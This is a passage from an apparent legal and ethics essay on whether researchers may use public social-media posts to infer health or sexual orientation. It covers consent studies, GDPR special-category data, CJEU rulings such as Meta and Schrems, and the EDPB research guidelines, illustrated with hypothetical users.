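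The contradiction in the British survey arises partly because the questions were about different uses of tweets. The 84% who were unconcerned or only slightly concerned were answering about universities using their tweets for research, while the 80% who expected to be asked were answering about researchers publishing them. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers keep collecting tweets without explicit consent but ask before quoting anyone. This is a sensible reading of their data, but they did not ask how people would feel about researchers using a model to assess their health.

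Researchers can easily treat the 84% figure as a substitute for permission. In *Addendum*, a correction to their study of autistic Twitter users, Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues (2024) respond that a considerable number of people are still concerned. They could have added that many of the unconcerned also expected a say.

### What happens when researchers ask

*Variations in Facebook Posting Patterns Across Validated Patient Health Conditions* describes how University of Pennsylvania researchers approached adults in a hospital emergency department between March and October 2014 and asked to see their social-media posts and medical records together. A research assistant went through a written consent form with each patient and gave them a copy. The patient then logged in to Facebook and added an app, which first showed a screen listing the information it would extract.

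Padrez, Ungar and colleagues (2015) report the results of this recruitment in *Linking social media and medical record data*. The team approached 5,256 patients, of whom 2,717 used Facebook or Twitter. Of those users, 1,432 joined the study, and 1,008 of the people who joined shared their posts. The researchers give this as 71% of those who had joined, but it is 37% of all the social-media users they approached. The trade publication Healthcare Dive wrongly reported that 71% of more than 5,000 patients had agreed. It also reported that people who refused cited privacy, and that some feared for their jobs.

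By the end of 2017, 4,587 patients had agreed to share their Facebook posts, according to *Social media language of healthcare super-utilizers*.

Asking also produced better data, because the researchers could look up a patient's diagnosis instead of guessing it from posts. *Facebook Language Predicts Depression in Medical Records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018) used posts from 683 of these patients, 114 of whom had a diagnosis of depression in their medical records. The 683 came from nearly 1,200 people who had agreed to provide both their posts and their records, according to Stony Brook University's *Social Media Posts Can Predict Depression*.

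Participation can be very low without a research assistant at the bedside. In *data donation*, people download their own data from a platform and pass it to researchers. *Linking Individual-Level Facebook Posts With Psychological and Health Data* reports an attempt at this with middle-aged and older women in a long-running American health study, who were already used to answering questions about their health. Of the 309 women invited, 52 consented and only three tried to transfer their data. The researchers fixed a technical fault, simplified the instructions and wrote again to 49 women who had consented but sent nothing. They received no more data and gave up.

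Patients in a study of opioid addiction were more willing to share their data. *Patient Engagement in a Multimodal Digital Phenotyping Study of Opioid Use Disorder* reports that 49 of 56 people with social-media accounts agreed to provide it, but only a little over half of those 49 downloaded it. In both projects, many people who had agreed dropped out at the technical stage, so counting them as refusals would overstate how many people object to sharing.

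Users don't have to download anything to share their public tweets, so asking for them is a cleaner test of willingness to share. In online surveys, 24% of people asked in Belgium and 27% in the United States agreed to let researchers link their public tweets to their survey answers. In face-to-face interviews in Saudi Arabia, 45% agreed.

### How much asking distorts the sample

Results can be accurate even when few people agree. The error that refusals introduce into an average equals the share of people who refuse multiplied by the difference between the averages of those who agree and those who refuse. If the two groups are alike, even a small sample gives roughly the right answer.

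In the emergency-department study, the people who shared their posts were slightly younger than those who did not (29 on average, against 32), more likely to post at least once a day (42% against 29%) and more likely to have private insurance. Of the social-media users, 63% did not share. If everyone who refused resembled the non-sharers in this comparison, the sample's average age would be less than two years too low, and the sample would overstate daily posting by about eight percentage points. Researchers can correct for errors of that size if they know the age and posting habits of the people they approached.

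Illness itself is a harder problem, because the people who are afraid of losing their jobs may be the ones with diagnoses to hide. The evidence on this is thin. In the Belgian, American and Saudi surveys, people who agreed to link their tweets did not differ significantly from the others on any health measure. The opioid study found no significant differences in consent by age, gender or ethnicity, but with only 56 people it could easily have missed one. All 27 women with accounts agreed, compared with 20 of 27 men. Where only three of 309 people tried to send data, the number is too small to show much about bias.

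Scraping also produces a biased sample. It misses people who post only for friends or stop posting when they are depressed, and a search for stated diagnoses finds Ana but not someone who keeps the same diagnosis private. Scraping and asking for consent both lose people who write too little. Of the 4,587 patients who shared their Facebook posts, only 1,830 had written enough in English for the researchers to analyse. Since both samples are skewed, researchers who reject consent because of bias should show that their scraped sample is less skewed.

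The Pennsylvania study weakens the claim that consent is impracticable when the aim is to train a model. Its researchers recruited thousands of people, though this took years, staff and a place to meet them. A model trained only on volunteers might work less well for people who refuse, so its developers would need to test for that. When the aim is to judge one individual, selection bias does not matter, because if Ben says no, the system does not assess him.

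The claim is stronger for tracking trends, because a change in the refusal rate could be mistaken for a change in depression. Even there, Jaiswal and colleagues recommend developing ways to obtain consent on a large scale, though they accept that asking separately for every large study can be impractical. Researchers could also announce a study and let people opt out. That would not be consent, but it would address a concern from the 2016 survey, in which two thirds of respondents were uncomfortable with never hearing about the research.

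## When a post counts as health or sexual-orientation data

Under the GDPR, a controller needs a legal basis, such as consent or legitimate interest, for every use of personal data. Special-category data also need one of the exceptions in Article 9, so a post's category heavily affects what the controller may do with it. Ana's diagnosis is easy to classify, but Ben's and Chloe's posts are harder because someone has to draw a conclusion from them.

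### The definitions

Article 4(15) of the GDPR defines health data as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that "reveal information about his or her health status". Recital 35, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles, extends this to past and future health. A diagnosis therefore remains health data after the person recovers, and a prediction that someone will become depressed next year is already health data. The label "not depressed" also describes a person's health status, so the definition appears to cover data about healthy controls as well as patients.

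Article 9(1) protects data concerning a person's "sex life or sexual orientation", terms the GDPR does not define. The article does not list gender identity. Chloe's forum is for transgender, gay and bisexual teenagers, so her presence there does not point to one protected fact as clearly as Ana's diagnosis does.

### Facts that a reader could deduce

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, has twice ruled on whether data count as sensitive when they reveal a sensitive fact only by inference.

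The earlier case is *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). OT ran a publicly funded environmental organisation in Lithuania. An anti-corruption law required people in such jobs to declare their interests and name their spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published much of this information online. OT never filed a declaration, and the commission found that he had broken the law. He challenged the decision in court, arguing that publication would invade his privacy and that of the people he had to name. The Lithuanian court pointed out that a partner's name could show that someone was living with a person of the same sex.

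The CJEU held that publishing data "liable to disclose indirectly" a person's sexual orientation counts as processing special-category data. The wording of Article 9 gave some support to a narrower reading, because it covers data "revealing" ethnic origin or political opinions but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, which suggests a more direct link. On that reading, a spouse's name would not be orientation data. The court rejected it partly because the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal", and partly because it would defeat the purpose of giving sensitive facts extra protection. OT had not filed a declaration from which anyone could have deduced anything, so the court was considering what such data could disclose.

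In the later case, *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), a German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon, including some that need no prescription. Customers entered their name, a delivery address and details about the medicine. A rival pharmacist sued for unfair competition, arguing that these orders were health data and that the seller needed the customers' explicit consent.

In a non-binding opinion before the ruling, the court's Advocate General thought that orders for non-prescription medicines were not health data. He accepted that data can reveal health indirectly, as Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* explains. But according to Matheson's *CJEU Publishes a Flurry of GDPR Related Decisions*, he found the link between an order and the customer's health too tenuous, and the conclusions too hypothetical or imprecise. Someone who orders hay-fever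 tablets may be buying them for a spouse, or just in case.

The judges disagreed, holding that data are health data if they are "capable of revealing" someone's health status through "an intellectual operation involving collation or deduction". An order connects a person to a medicine with known uses, so it is health data even if the medicine needs no prescription. *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, an academic commentary, notes that the court required only "a certain degree of probability" that the customer would take the medicine.

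The information can also concern someone other than the customer. In *Prescription Medicines and the GDPR*, the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran gives the example of an order that mentions a family member. By the same reasoning, a parent's public post about a child's autism is health data about the child.

### Grindr and Xandr

Norwegian authorities and courts have applied similar reasoning to people who use a particular service, a situation close to Chloe's. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. In January 2020 the Norwegian Consumer Council complained to Norway's data-protection authority, Datatilsynet, about Grindr and five advertising companies. Grindr is a dating app aimed at gay, bisexual, transgender and queer people.

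The authority fined Grindr NOK 65 million (about €6.5 million) for sharing data that included users' locations, IP addresses, advertising IDs, ages and genders. None of these details shows that a person is gay, but the authority reasoned that someone's use of Grindr "strongly indicates that they belong to a sexual minority" (quoted in ITPro's *Grindr given €6.5 million GDPR fine for selling special category user data*).

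Oslo District Court agreed that registered use of Grindr is information about a person's sexual relationships or orientation, as heise online's *Data protection* reports. The Borgarting Court of Appeal also upheld the NOK 65 million fine against Grindr in October 2025. According to PPC Land's *Norwegian court upholds €6.5m Grindr fine for data sharing violations*, it ruled that an App ID, the code that told advertisers which app a person was using, was enough to count as sensitive data. Digital Policy Alert's *Borgarting Court of Appeal upheld NOK 65 million fine against Grindr* reports that the court found the users' consent invalid because they had to accept the data sharing to use the service.

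On 2 October 2026 the authority fined one of the advertising companies, Xandr, NOK 92 million (about €8.5–8.6 million). Xandr took part in the automated auctions that decide which advertisement a Grindr user sees. According to the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), the authority found that Xandr had processed at least the fact that people were using Grindr, along with their advertising IDs and IP addresses, and that this was data concerning sexual orientation.

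Xandr argued that it was only following Grindr's instructions and that obtaining consent was Grindr's job, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*. The authority answered that "accountability cannot be outsourced" and that each company had to check for itself that the consent was valid. Xandr can still appeal. A Microsoft representative said the breaches may have happened before Microsoft bought Xandr, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Norveç, kişisel verileri izinsiz paylaşan Microsoft'un reklam platformu Xandr'e para cezası verdi* (2026). The dates support this, since the investigation covered a period ending in April 2020 and Microsoft bought Xandr in June 2022.

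The name of Chloe's forum reveals much the same thing as Grindr's App ID. It is weaker evidence, because friends, parents and teenagers who are still unsure may also post there. But Grindr's users also include transgender people, who may have any sexual orientation, and this did not change the outcome for Xandr. So a researcher who scrapes Chloe's forum and stores its name with her username probably holds data about her sexual orientation. A second laboratory that downloads the dataset should not assume that the first one dealt with the legal questions.

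Chloe's posts are public, unlike Grindr's user data. This difference affects whether an exception to the ban applies, an issue that arose in *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21), but it doesn't change what kind of data the posts are.

The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR that could change the result for advertising companies. According to noyb's *Privacy win* (2026), they would take online tracking IDs outside the law. A company that held only such IDs might then have no personal data, in which case Article 9 would not apply. According to the German news site Netzpolitik's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage, EU member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, but the groups in the European Parliament were still far from agreement earlier that month.

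### The AI Act's biometric limit

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer their sexual orientation, sex life, race, political opinions, trade-union membership, or religious or philosophical beliefs. This sounds as if it should help Chloe. The Act defines biometric data as personal data, such as facial images, that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

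The ban would therefore cover a system that guessed Chloe's orientation from her face in a selfie, but not one that guessed it from what she writes. A model that infers her orientation from a forum post about a girl she likes is using the meaning of her words, not measurements of her body or the way she moves.

A lawyer could argue that "behavioural characteristics" is broad enough to include punctuation habits, since typing rhythm is a familiar behavioural biometric. Even then, the ban would only cover systems that work from style, and a language model can usually rely on content. The ban also leaves out health, so it would not stop a system from inferring Ben's depression, even from his face. For inferences from text, Chloe and Ben have to rely on the GDPR, whose rules depend on what data reveal, not on whether they come from a face or a sentence.

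### How far the category reaches

If data count as sensitive whenever they could reveal a sensitive fact, it is hard to say which posts fall outside the category. Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference* predicted after the Lithuanian case that the ruling would significantly affect organisations that process personal data. Language models have made the problem much larger. A model tested by Jin and colleagues could link Weibo users to a health community from their ordinary posts alone. On a literal reading of the ruling, even those users' remarks about food and television are health data.

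The two cases can be read more narrowly. In both, an ordinary person could work out the sensitive fact from one or two pieces of data and some general knowledge. No one can do that with Ben's remarks about football. A model that finds a statistical pattern across hundreds of posts is not obviously performing the "intellectual operation" the judges had in mind, and neither case involved such a model. But the CJEU also insisted on a broad interpretation to protect people well, which counts against excluding a method simply because a machine carries it out.

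Three tests could determine whether a post counts as health or sexual-orientation data: what the data could reveal (a *capability test*), what the controller is trying to find out (an *intention test*), and what the controller has actually concluded (an *inference test*).

| | Capability test | Intention test | Inference test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Health data, because she states her diagnosis | Health data in a study of depression, but not in a study of slang | Health data once someone records her diagnosis |
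| **Ben** | Health data only if a model's statistical guess counts as revealing his health | Health data in a study of depression, but not in a study of football fans | His posts are ordinary data, but a depression score is health data |
| **Chloe** | Orientation data, because of the forum's name | Orientation data only if the controller is interested in orientation | Orientation data once someone labels her or draws the conclusion |

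The intention test gives the wrong result for Ana. A linguist who collects her post to study slang has no interest in her depression, but a leak of the linguist's files would still expose her diagnosis. The CJEU has also rejected the test as a general limit on Article 9. As Mason Hayes & Curran explain, the article applies whether or not the controller aims to obtain sensitive information.

The purpose of collecting posts can still be good evidence that they reveal health information. If a laboratory collects Ben's posts to detect depression, it can hardly argue that they reveal nothing about his health, because that would mean admitting that its system does not work.

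The inference test is the easiest to apply to Ben. PANELFIT's *Categories of data collected through social media*, part of a set of research guidelines, recommends treating sensitive inferences about an identifiable person as special-category data even when they come from ordinary data. But used alone, this test protects people too late. Someone could publish a list of usernames from Chloe's forum without writing down a conclusion about them, and readers would draw it themselves. The Lithuanian case concerned this kind of disclosure.

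Combining the three works better than using any one alone. Data should count as sensitive if they state a sensitive fact or if an ordinary reader could work it out, which covers Ana and Chloe. If only a model could find the fact, the data should count as sensitive once someone sets out to find it. Ben's posts would then be ordinary data for the football researcher and health data for the depression researcher. This rule is more lenient than a literal reading of the CJEU's words, so a cautious controller would not rely on it.

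For most AI health analysis, the choice of test makes little difference. A team that scores people for depression meets all three tests by the time it has a result, so it needs an exception to Article 9 before it runs the model. The same applies to a team that wants only a monthly average but produces a score for each username along the way. The tests give different results for people who hold posts for other reasons, such as the football researcher, the host of a Reddit archive or a company that trains a general-purpose language model.

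### When the inference is wrong

A score that wrongly labels Ben as depressed still counts as health data. Mason Hayes & Curran point out that under the pharmacy judgment, Article 9 applies whether or not the information is accurate. This makes sense because an employer who sees a false score may treat Ben just as badly as if it were true. If only correct inferences counted, people would have less protection from less accurate systems. A controller would also have to find out whether Ben was depressed before it knew which rules applied.

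The pharmacy case does suggest a limit, because it calls for some probability that the conclusion is right. Suppose a company assigned depression scores by rolling dice. Ben's posts would then reveal nothing about his health, because the company had not used them. But his score would still be presented as a measure of his mental health, and an employer who bought it could not tell that it came from dice. So it is better to judge the posts by how well they support a conclusion about his health, and the score by what it is presented as measuring.

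Real systems predict better than chance, but not always by much, as UMer's results suggest. The CJEU did not specify how likely a conclusion has to be, so a laboratory with a mediocre model could argue that the posts it collected are not health data, though it could not argue the same about the model's scores.

### Solove's dilemma

The privacy scholar Daniel Solove (2026) argues in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* that privacy laws face problems whether or not they recognise inferences.

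If a law ignores inferences, a company can avoid the rules on sensitive data by collecting ordinary data and deducing the sensitive data from it. Solove gives the example of Target, which used customers' purchases to infer that they were pregnant. Consent does not solve this problem, because the customers could not agree to reveal something they did not know they were revealing.

If the law does recognise inferences, any data that could support a sensitive inference become sensitive too. Solove cites an overview of 327 studies in which researchers inferred traits including health, religion and sexual orientation. No one can list the risky data in advance, because models keep finding patterns that nobody expected. In an earlier article, summarised on TeachPrivacy, Solove concluded that nearly all personal data can arguably be sensitive. Sensitive data would then get no special protection,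 because the category would cover nearly everything.

Some of his examples are weaker than they look. One study inferred drug use from Facebook likes with 65% accuracy, which means little without knowing how many of the people used drugs. But his argument doesn't need every inference to be accurate. Solow-Niederman (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about consent in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, arguing that people cannot anticipate which of their data need protecting when apparently irrelevant details can contribute to a prediction. Even someone who posted nothing might not be safe, because a model can use their contacts' posts, as in the suicide study by Shimgekar and colleagues.

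The best reply is that a law can regulate the act of inferring instead of classifying every piece of data beforehand. Ben's posts can stay ordinary data when a football club uses them to sell him a season ticket, with stricter rules applying once someone sets out to estimate his mental health. The law doesn't need a complete list of risky data, because a controller who asks a model about depression knows it is seeking health information. Some American states have moved in this direction by including inferences in their legal definitions of health data. Tech Policy Press' *AI, Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* proposes going further by regulating the ability to make sensitive inferences, partly through compulsory impact assessments.

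Solove could fairly say that making this reply means conceding much of his case. He proposes regulating how people use data and the harm that might result, and a rule about drawing inferences from data is a rule about use. But such a rule can still list protected subjects, such as health and sexual orientation, even if there is no workable way to list the data that should be protected.

He also overstates how much the GDPR depends on consent when he writes that it "requires opt-in". Consent is only one of several legal bases, and the GDPR limits what controllers may collect and why, even when people have agreed. If consent failed, it would do more damage to an American law built on privacy notices and opt-outs than to the GDPR.

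The reply works less well for general-purpose language models. A developer may scrape millions of posts without intending to infer anything about anyone's health, but years later a user could paste in Ben's posts and ask whether he seems depressed. If the law applies only to the act of inferring health information, responsibility may fall on a user whom regulators are unlikely to notice. If it applies to any data that could reveal health information, the developer needed an Article 9 exception before collecting Ben's posts.

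## The European exception for data a person has manifestly made public

Article 9 of the GDPR bans *processing* special-category data, which means collecting, storing, analysing or otherwise using it, but lists ten exceptions. Article 9(2)(e) looks the most promising for anyone who wants to analyse public posts. It covers data "manifestly made public by the data subject", the *data subject* being the person the data are about. The EU's highest court has interpreted almost every word of this exception strictly, even though the wording appears to support the publication argument that a researcher may use Ana's diagnosis because she posted it where anyone could read it.

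### The wording

The leading case is the CJEU's *Meta Platforms Inc and Others v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023). In February 2019 the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, decided that Facebook's owner was abusing its dominant position through its terms on personal data. Facebook was collecting data about its users' visits to other websites and apps and linking that data to their accounts. Some websites deal with sensitive subjects such as health or sexual orientation. A German court asked the CJEU whether people who visit such a site, type information into it or click its "Like" button have manifestly made that information public.

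The word "manifestly" sets a high bar. In paragraph 77 of the judgment, the CJEU asks whether the person intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the data accessible to the general public. Visiting a website fails this test because visitors expect only the site's operator to know about the visit. The judges said they had to interpret the provision strictly because it is an exception to a ban. The Swiss data-law website datenrecht.ch calls that reasoning nonsense and argues that lawyers should interpret exceptions by the same methods as any other rule. It may be right about exceptions in general, but the word "manifestly" would justify a strict reading here anyway.

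"Made public" means opened to an unlimited number of people. Under paragraphs 81 and 82, people who type something into a site or click a button meet this condition only if the site's settings let them choose their audience, they fully understood those settings, and they clearly chose everyone. If the site has no such settings, paragraph 83 requires something close to consent. The site must have told people beforehand that anyone could see the information, and they must have explicitly agreed. A Facebook post for friends only is therefore outside the exception, however many friends the author has.

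The last words, "by the data subject", limit the exception to data about the person who published them. Suppose Ana's sister writes in a public post that Ana has been in hospital with depression. Ana did not make this public herself, so a researcher cannot use the exception for what the post reveals about her. This is true even if Ana has already posted her diagnosis, because she did not mention the hospital. If Ana publicly reposts her sister's message, the exception might apply, because she has then acted to make the information public herself.

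If Ana writes that her mother was depressed too, the exception may cover Ana's depression but not her mother's, and a program that copies the whole post collects data about both. The same rule applies to parents' posts about their children's health.

### Schrems v Meta

Fifteen months later, in *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the court had to decide how much data people release when they make one sensitive fact public. The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems had brought the case against Meta.

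Schrems had never mentioned his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile, according to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024). He said he still regularly received advertisements aimed at gay people and invitations to gay events. Facebook could track visits to other websites, including sites for a gay audience, through small pieces of code that those sites had installed.

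On 12 February 2019, Schrems spoke at a panel discussion in Vienna at the invitation of the European Commission's office in Austria. He mentioned his sexual orientation to criticise how Facebook handled data about it. According to the *Opinion of Advocate General Rantos* (2024), 189 people had registered for free tickets, and the organisers broadcast the discussion live. A recording later appeared as a podcast and on the Commission's YouTube channel.

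Austria's Supreme Court asked whether this remark allowed Meta to use other data about Schrems's orientation to choose advertisements for him. Meta had never claimed that it did. Rantos, whose opinion did not bind the judges, thought this made the question irrelevant, but he answered it in case they disagreed.

The judges accepted that Schrems might have manifestly made his orientation public, and left the Austrian court to decide whether he had. But they held that even if he had, the remark did not authorise Meta to use other data about his orientation, such as data from outside websites and apps. According to datenrecht.ch, they reasoned that the exception must be read strictly, so one public statement cannot remove the protection from all data about a person's orientation. They also reasoned that publishing a fact does not amount to consent to the use of other data about it.

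According to noyb's *CJEU*, Schrems also argued that his remark could not have authorised Meta's processing of the other data, because he made it years afterwards. His lawyer, Katharina Raabe-Stuppnig, warned of a "huge chilling effect on free speech" if people lost their data protection by criticising unlawful processing in public.

Meta's browsing data pointed to something that anyone could by then have learned from YouTube, yet the court still protected those data. The exception therefore covers only the data a person publishes, not other records of the same fact. If Ana's post qualifies, a researcher may use it, but a pharmacy's record of her antidepressants and the messages she sends only to friends remain protected, even though they reveal the same illness.

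The ruling is fairly narrow. It concerns a social network that used data from outside its platform for advertising. A university that analyses only public posts does none of this. But the court's first reason, that the exception must be read strictly, does not depend on advertising.

### What researchers should check

The EDPB applied both judgments to research in *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), which it adopted in April as a draft for consultation. The board took comments until 25 June, according to *guidelines on data processing for scientific research* on the Icelandic government portal Ísland.is. It does not seem to have published a final version by early December, so the details could still change.

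In paragraphs 68 to 72, the board repeats the court's test for data that people have manifestly made public. It gives one example of a clear affirmative action: taking part in a public event that the organisers broadcast online. It then tells researchers what to check on social media.

Paragraph 70 contains the most demanding check. Researchers should examine the platform's settings to verify that users can post publicly only after changing them, knowing that everyone will be able to see what they post. Taken literally, this would exclude much of the material that AI health researchers use. An account on X is public unless its owner restricts it. Posts in an open Reddit forum are public too, and the author has no setting that limits them to chosen readers. Ana could publish her diagnosis on either platform without changing any settings.

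There is a case for reading paragraph 70 less literally. Schrems had no settings to adjust when he spoke in Vienna, yet the court thought he might have met the test. In example 10, the board applies the exception to political scientists at a public university who study opinions that politicians have published on social media or in the press, and it doesn't mention settings. This suggests that settings are one way to prove what someone intended, and that other evidence might do instead. If Ana begins her post with "I want everybody to know this", those words show her intention more clearly than any setting could.

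However, the 2023 judgment makes this reading hard to defend when someone types information into a website. For sites that relate to a sensitive category, such as a depression forum, it requires either a real choice of audience or explicit agreement after a warning. The judges were thinking of data that Facebook collected without users seeing it, so they might be less strict about a post plainly addressed to strangers. Until a court decides, Ana's post is less likely to qualify for the exception on a platform that is public by default than on one where she had to choose to make it public.

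In paragraph 71 the board tells researchers to consider who published the data and in what context. When influencers or video bloggers post sensitive facts about themselves, this can indicate that they meant to make those facts public, but a photo posted by a friend or relative does not. The case for applying the exception is therefore stronger if Ana tells her story in a campaign video than if she mentions her diagnosis while answering a stranger in a support forum. Both are open to anyone, but only the video is clearly meant for the general public. The draft does not explain how much the context should count against the exception when a post's settings are fully public.

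Paragraph 72 extends the Schrems ruling to research. Publishing sensitive data at one time and in one context does not make a person's other data in the same category public. A team that finds Ana's diagnosis and then downloads the rest of her timeline, as Jin and colleagues did with many Weibo users, therefore has to ask whether she also made each of her other health disclosures public.

### The board's psychology study

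The board's Example 9 comes closest to AI health analysis. In it, a private psychology institute plans to collect health data from public profiles on one platform to study how frequent social media use affects young adults' psychological well-being.

The team reads the platform's privacy policy and checks its settings. It finds that users' data are not public unless the user actively chooses to make them so. The board accepts that the institute can therefore rely on the exception, with legitimate interest as its legal basis. The team pseudonymises the data before adding them to its dataset. It also informs the users through the platform and gives them a chance to object.

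This helps researchers because the institute doesn't need anyone's consent. But the team checks how the platform works, while the court's test depends on what each person intended. Someone might have opened their profile years ago to sell furniture and then written about a panic attack last week, having forgotten that strangers could see it. The team would learn little about that person's intention from reviewing the privacy policy. A careful team could also read a sample of the posts and drop those that seem to be written for friends.

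The example is also an easier case than most real projects. The institute uses a platform that is private by default and can contact the people it studies. A team working from an old Reddit archive might have neither advantage. The board does not say whether it would still allow the study if the institute could not inform the people it studies.

In comments on the EDPB draft, a group of bioethicists from the University of Toulouse and Inserm, the French medical research institute, wrote that the use of sensitive data from social media under this exception should be "exceptional and justified". That is stricter than the board's example, which treats the exception as an ordinary option for a well-run study. The group also asked the board to make clear that researchers who rely on the exception must still adopt the GDPR's safeguards for research. This would mostly add emphasis, since the draft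 already requires safeguards for all special-category data in research.

Example 9 refers to "personal data concerning health" on people's profiles but doesn't explain how the institute recognises such data, which is a large gap. Some users will have written that they are depressed. For a study of well-being, the institute would probably also want to know about those who haven't, and it would have to infer how they feel from their posts.

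### Facts the author never stated

Neither judgment decides whether the exception covers a health inference drawn from public posts. In Schrems's case, the data that revealed his sexual orientation were never public. Ben's posts about work, football and computer games are public, but the conclusion that he is depressed is not.

A researcher who wants to use Ben's posts could argue that the wording of the exception covers them, because it applies to data that a person has made public, and the model reads posts that Ben published. If those posts are health data because a model can deduce his health from them, then Ben has published health data. It would be odd to consider what the model can deduce when deciding whether the posts are sensitive, but to ignore it when deciding whether they are public.

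Rantos's opinion gives this argument some support. He wrote that once people knowingly make sensitive data public, the data become "ordinary" and the usual rules apply. Analysing ordinary data does not require an Article 9 exception.

The researcher could add that the CJEU's broad definition of special-category data is workable only if the exception is also broad. The definition could cover almost any long posting history. If the exception covered only facts that people state outright, someone studying how fans talk about football would need explicit consent or a special law to keep Ben's posts.

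The main argument against the researcher is that the court's test is about intention, and Ben meant to tell people about football, not about his health. Rantos's opinion also supports this side. He explains that people may give up the protection because they are best placed to judge what harm could follow from disclosing a sensitive fact. Ben could not make that judgement about a fact he did not know he was disclosing.

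Paragraph 64 of the EDPB's draft also supports this side, because it lists sensitive information inferred from other data as special-category data in its own right. If that is right, the depression score the researcher created for Ben is a separate piece of health data from the posts he published.

The exception should also cover some facts that people reveal without stating them. A better test is whether the author must have realised that ordinary readers would learn the fact from the post. A man who posts his wedding photographs for everyone to see, with his husband beside him, may never have written that he is gay, but the photographs pass the test because he knows what readers will conclude. Ben's remarks about football fail it, because an ordinary reader would learn nothing about his health from them.

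The best solution is to treat the posts and the score separately. The exception can cover Ben's posts if he clearly chose to make them public, which lets the football researcher keep them. It should not cover a depression score, so a researcher who wants to produce one needs another exception, such as Ben's explicit consent or a national law on research. This approach avoids most of the unworkable results without pretending that Ben disclosed an illness. Its weakness is that a company could collect posts under the exception and score them later without anyone checking.

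Separating the two also limits what a researcher can do with Ana's posts. If her post about her diagnosis meets the test, a team may record that she has said she has depression and use this as a label for training a model. But a system such as UMer would estimate her score on a depression questionnaire, and another might estimate her risk of suicide. Ana has published neither of these, and she might reasonably be happy for strangers to know her diagnosis but not her estimated risk of suicide.

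### What the exception leaves in place

Article 9(2)(e) lifts only the special ban on processing sensitive data. According to Rantos, data that a person has manifestly made public still have the same protection as any other personal data. A researcher who relies on the exception also needs a legal basis under Article 6, as the EDPB confirms in its draft guidelines on scraping, and must collect the data for a specific, legitimate purpose.

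The legal basis can fail even when the exception clearly applies. A common choice is legitimate interest, for which the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024*, adopted in final form in November 2026, set three conditions. The controller must have a legitimate interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must show that the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh it. Suppose Ana announces her diagnosis on television and posts the clip. A company that wants to train a depression detector might still be unable to use the clip if it could train an equally good detector on posts from volunteers.

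The exception also does not remove the duty to inform people. In Example 9, the institute tells users about the study even though they chose to make their profiles public. The GDPR excuses some controllers from contacting everyone individually for reasons such as disproportionate effort, but the data being public is not one of those reasons.

Controllers, including researchers, may also use only the data they need for their purpose, a principle called *data minimisation*. The CJEU applied it in the first part of its Schrems ruling, holding that Meta could not combine and analyse all the personal data it had obtained, without limits on time or type, to target advertising. A team that needs to know whether Ana has mentioned a diagnosis would struggle to justify copying everything she has posted since 2012.

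The GDPR lets EU countries set extra conditions for using health data, which the EDPB's research guidelines do not cover. A study of Ana's post could therefore meet every EU-wide requirement and still be unlawful in some countries.

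## European rules for research and for training models

Someone who cannot rely on the exception for data that people have manifestly made public may still find another Article 9 exception and a legal basis. Both are easier to find for scientific research than for training a commercial model, but researchers must protect the people they study in return.

### What counts as scientific research

Calling a project research is not enough to bring it under the GDPR's research provisions. The EDPB's draft research guidelines of April 2026 list six signs of genuine science:

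1. The team works methodically, normally from a research plan with a hypothesis or stated aim.
2. It follows the ethical standards of its field.
3. It shares its results, and others can check them, usually through peer review.
4. The researchers are qualified and free to choose their questions and methods and to publish what they find.
5. The work aims to increase society's general knowledge and wellbeing, even if it also aims to make money.
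6. It could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways.

A project that meets all six is presumed to be research. One that misses some can still qualify, but the controller has to justify this.

Companies as well as universities can qualify as doing research. In one of the board's examples, a start-up qualifies by studying bias in generative AI with a university, submitting the project to an ethics board and publishing a peer-reviewed paper. A retailer that analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing does not qualify, because it shares nothing and serves only its own commercial interests. A company that scores forum posts to improve its own wellbeing app seems much closer to the retailer than to the start-up.

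It is harder to classify a company that publishes a paper about its depression detector but keeps the data and the model secret. The guidelines allow some secrecy to protect trade secrets, so keeping them secret would not by itself disqualify the project. But if managers could have blocked the paper because the detector performed badly, the researchers were not free to publish.

### Reusing data for research

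Normally a controller may not collect data for one purpose and then use them for an incompatible one. Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, scientific research is presumed to be compatible with the original purpose, which is the controller's purpose in collecting the data, not the user's reason for posting.

This presumption is of little help to a team that scrapes a forum for a study, because research was its purpose from the start. It is more useful to a platform that shares posts with a university, or to a laboratory that reuses an old dataset. In the EDPB's example, an institute collects public social-media posts to study a dialect and later uses them to build a spelling app for another research project. The institute does not have to show that the two purposes are compatible, but it would have to if the app were purely commercial.

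The presumption also does not make the new use lawful by itself. Suppose a linguist collected Ana's posts to study slang and now wants to use them to study depression. The linguist can presume the new purpose is compatible, but still has to check that a legal basis and an Article 9 exception cover the new study.

### Legal bases for research

Public universities often rely on *public interest*, a legal basis that applies only if an EU or national law gives the controller a relevant task. The EDPB's examples of such laws include France's Research Code and Sweden's law on higher education. A private institute can also use this basis if such a law covers it.

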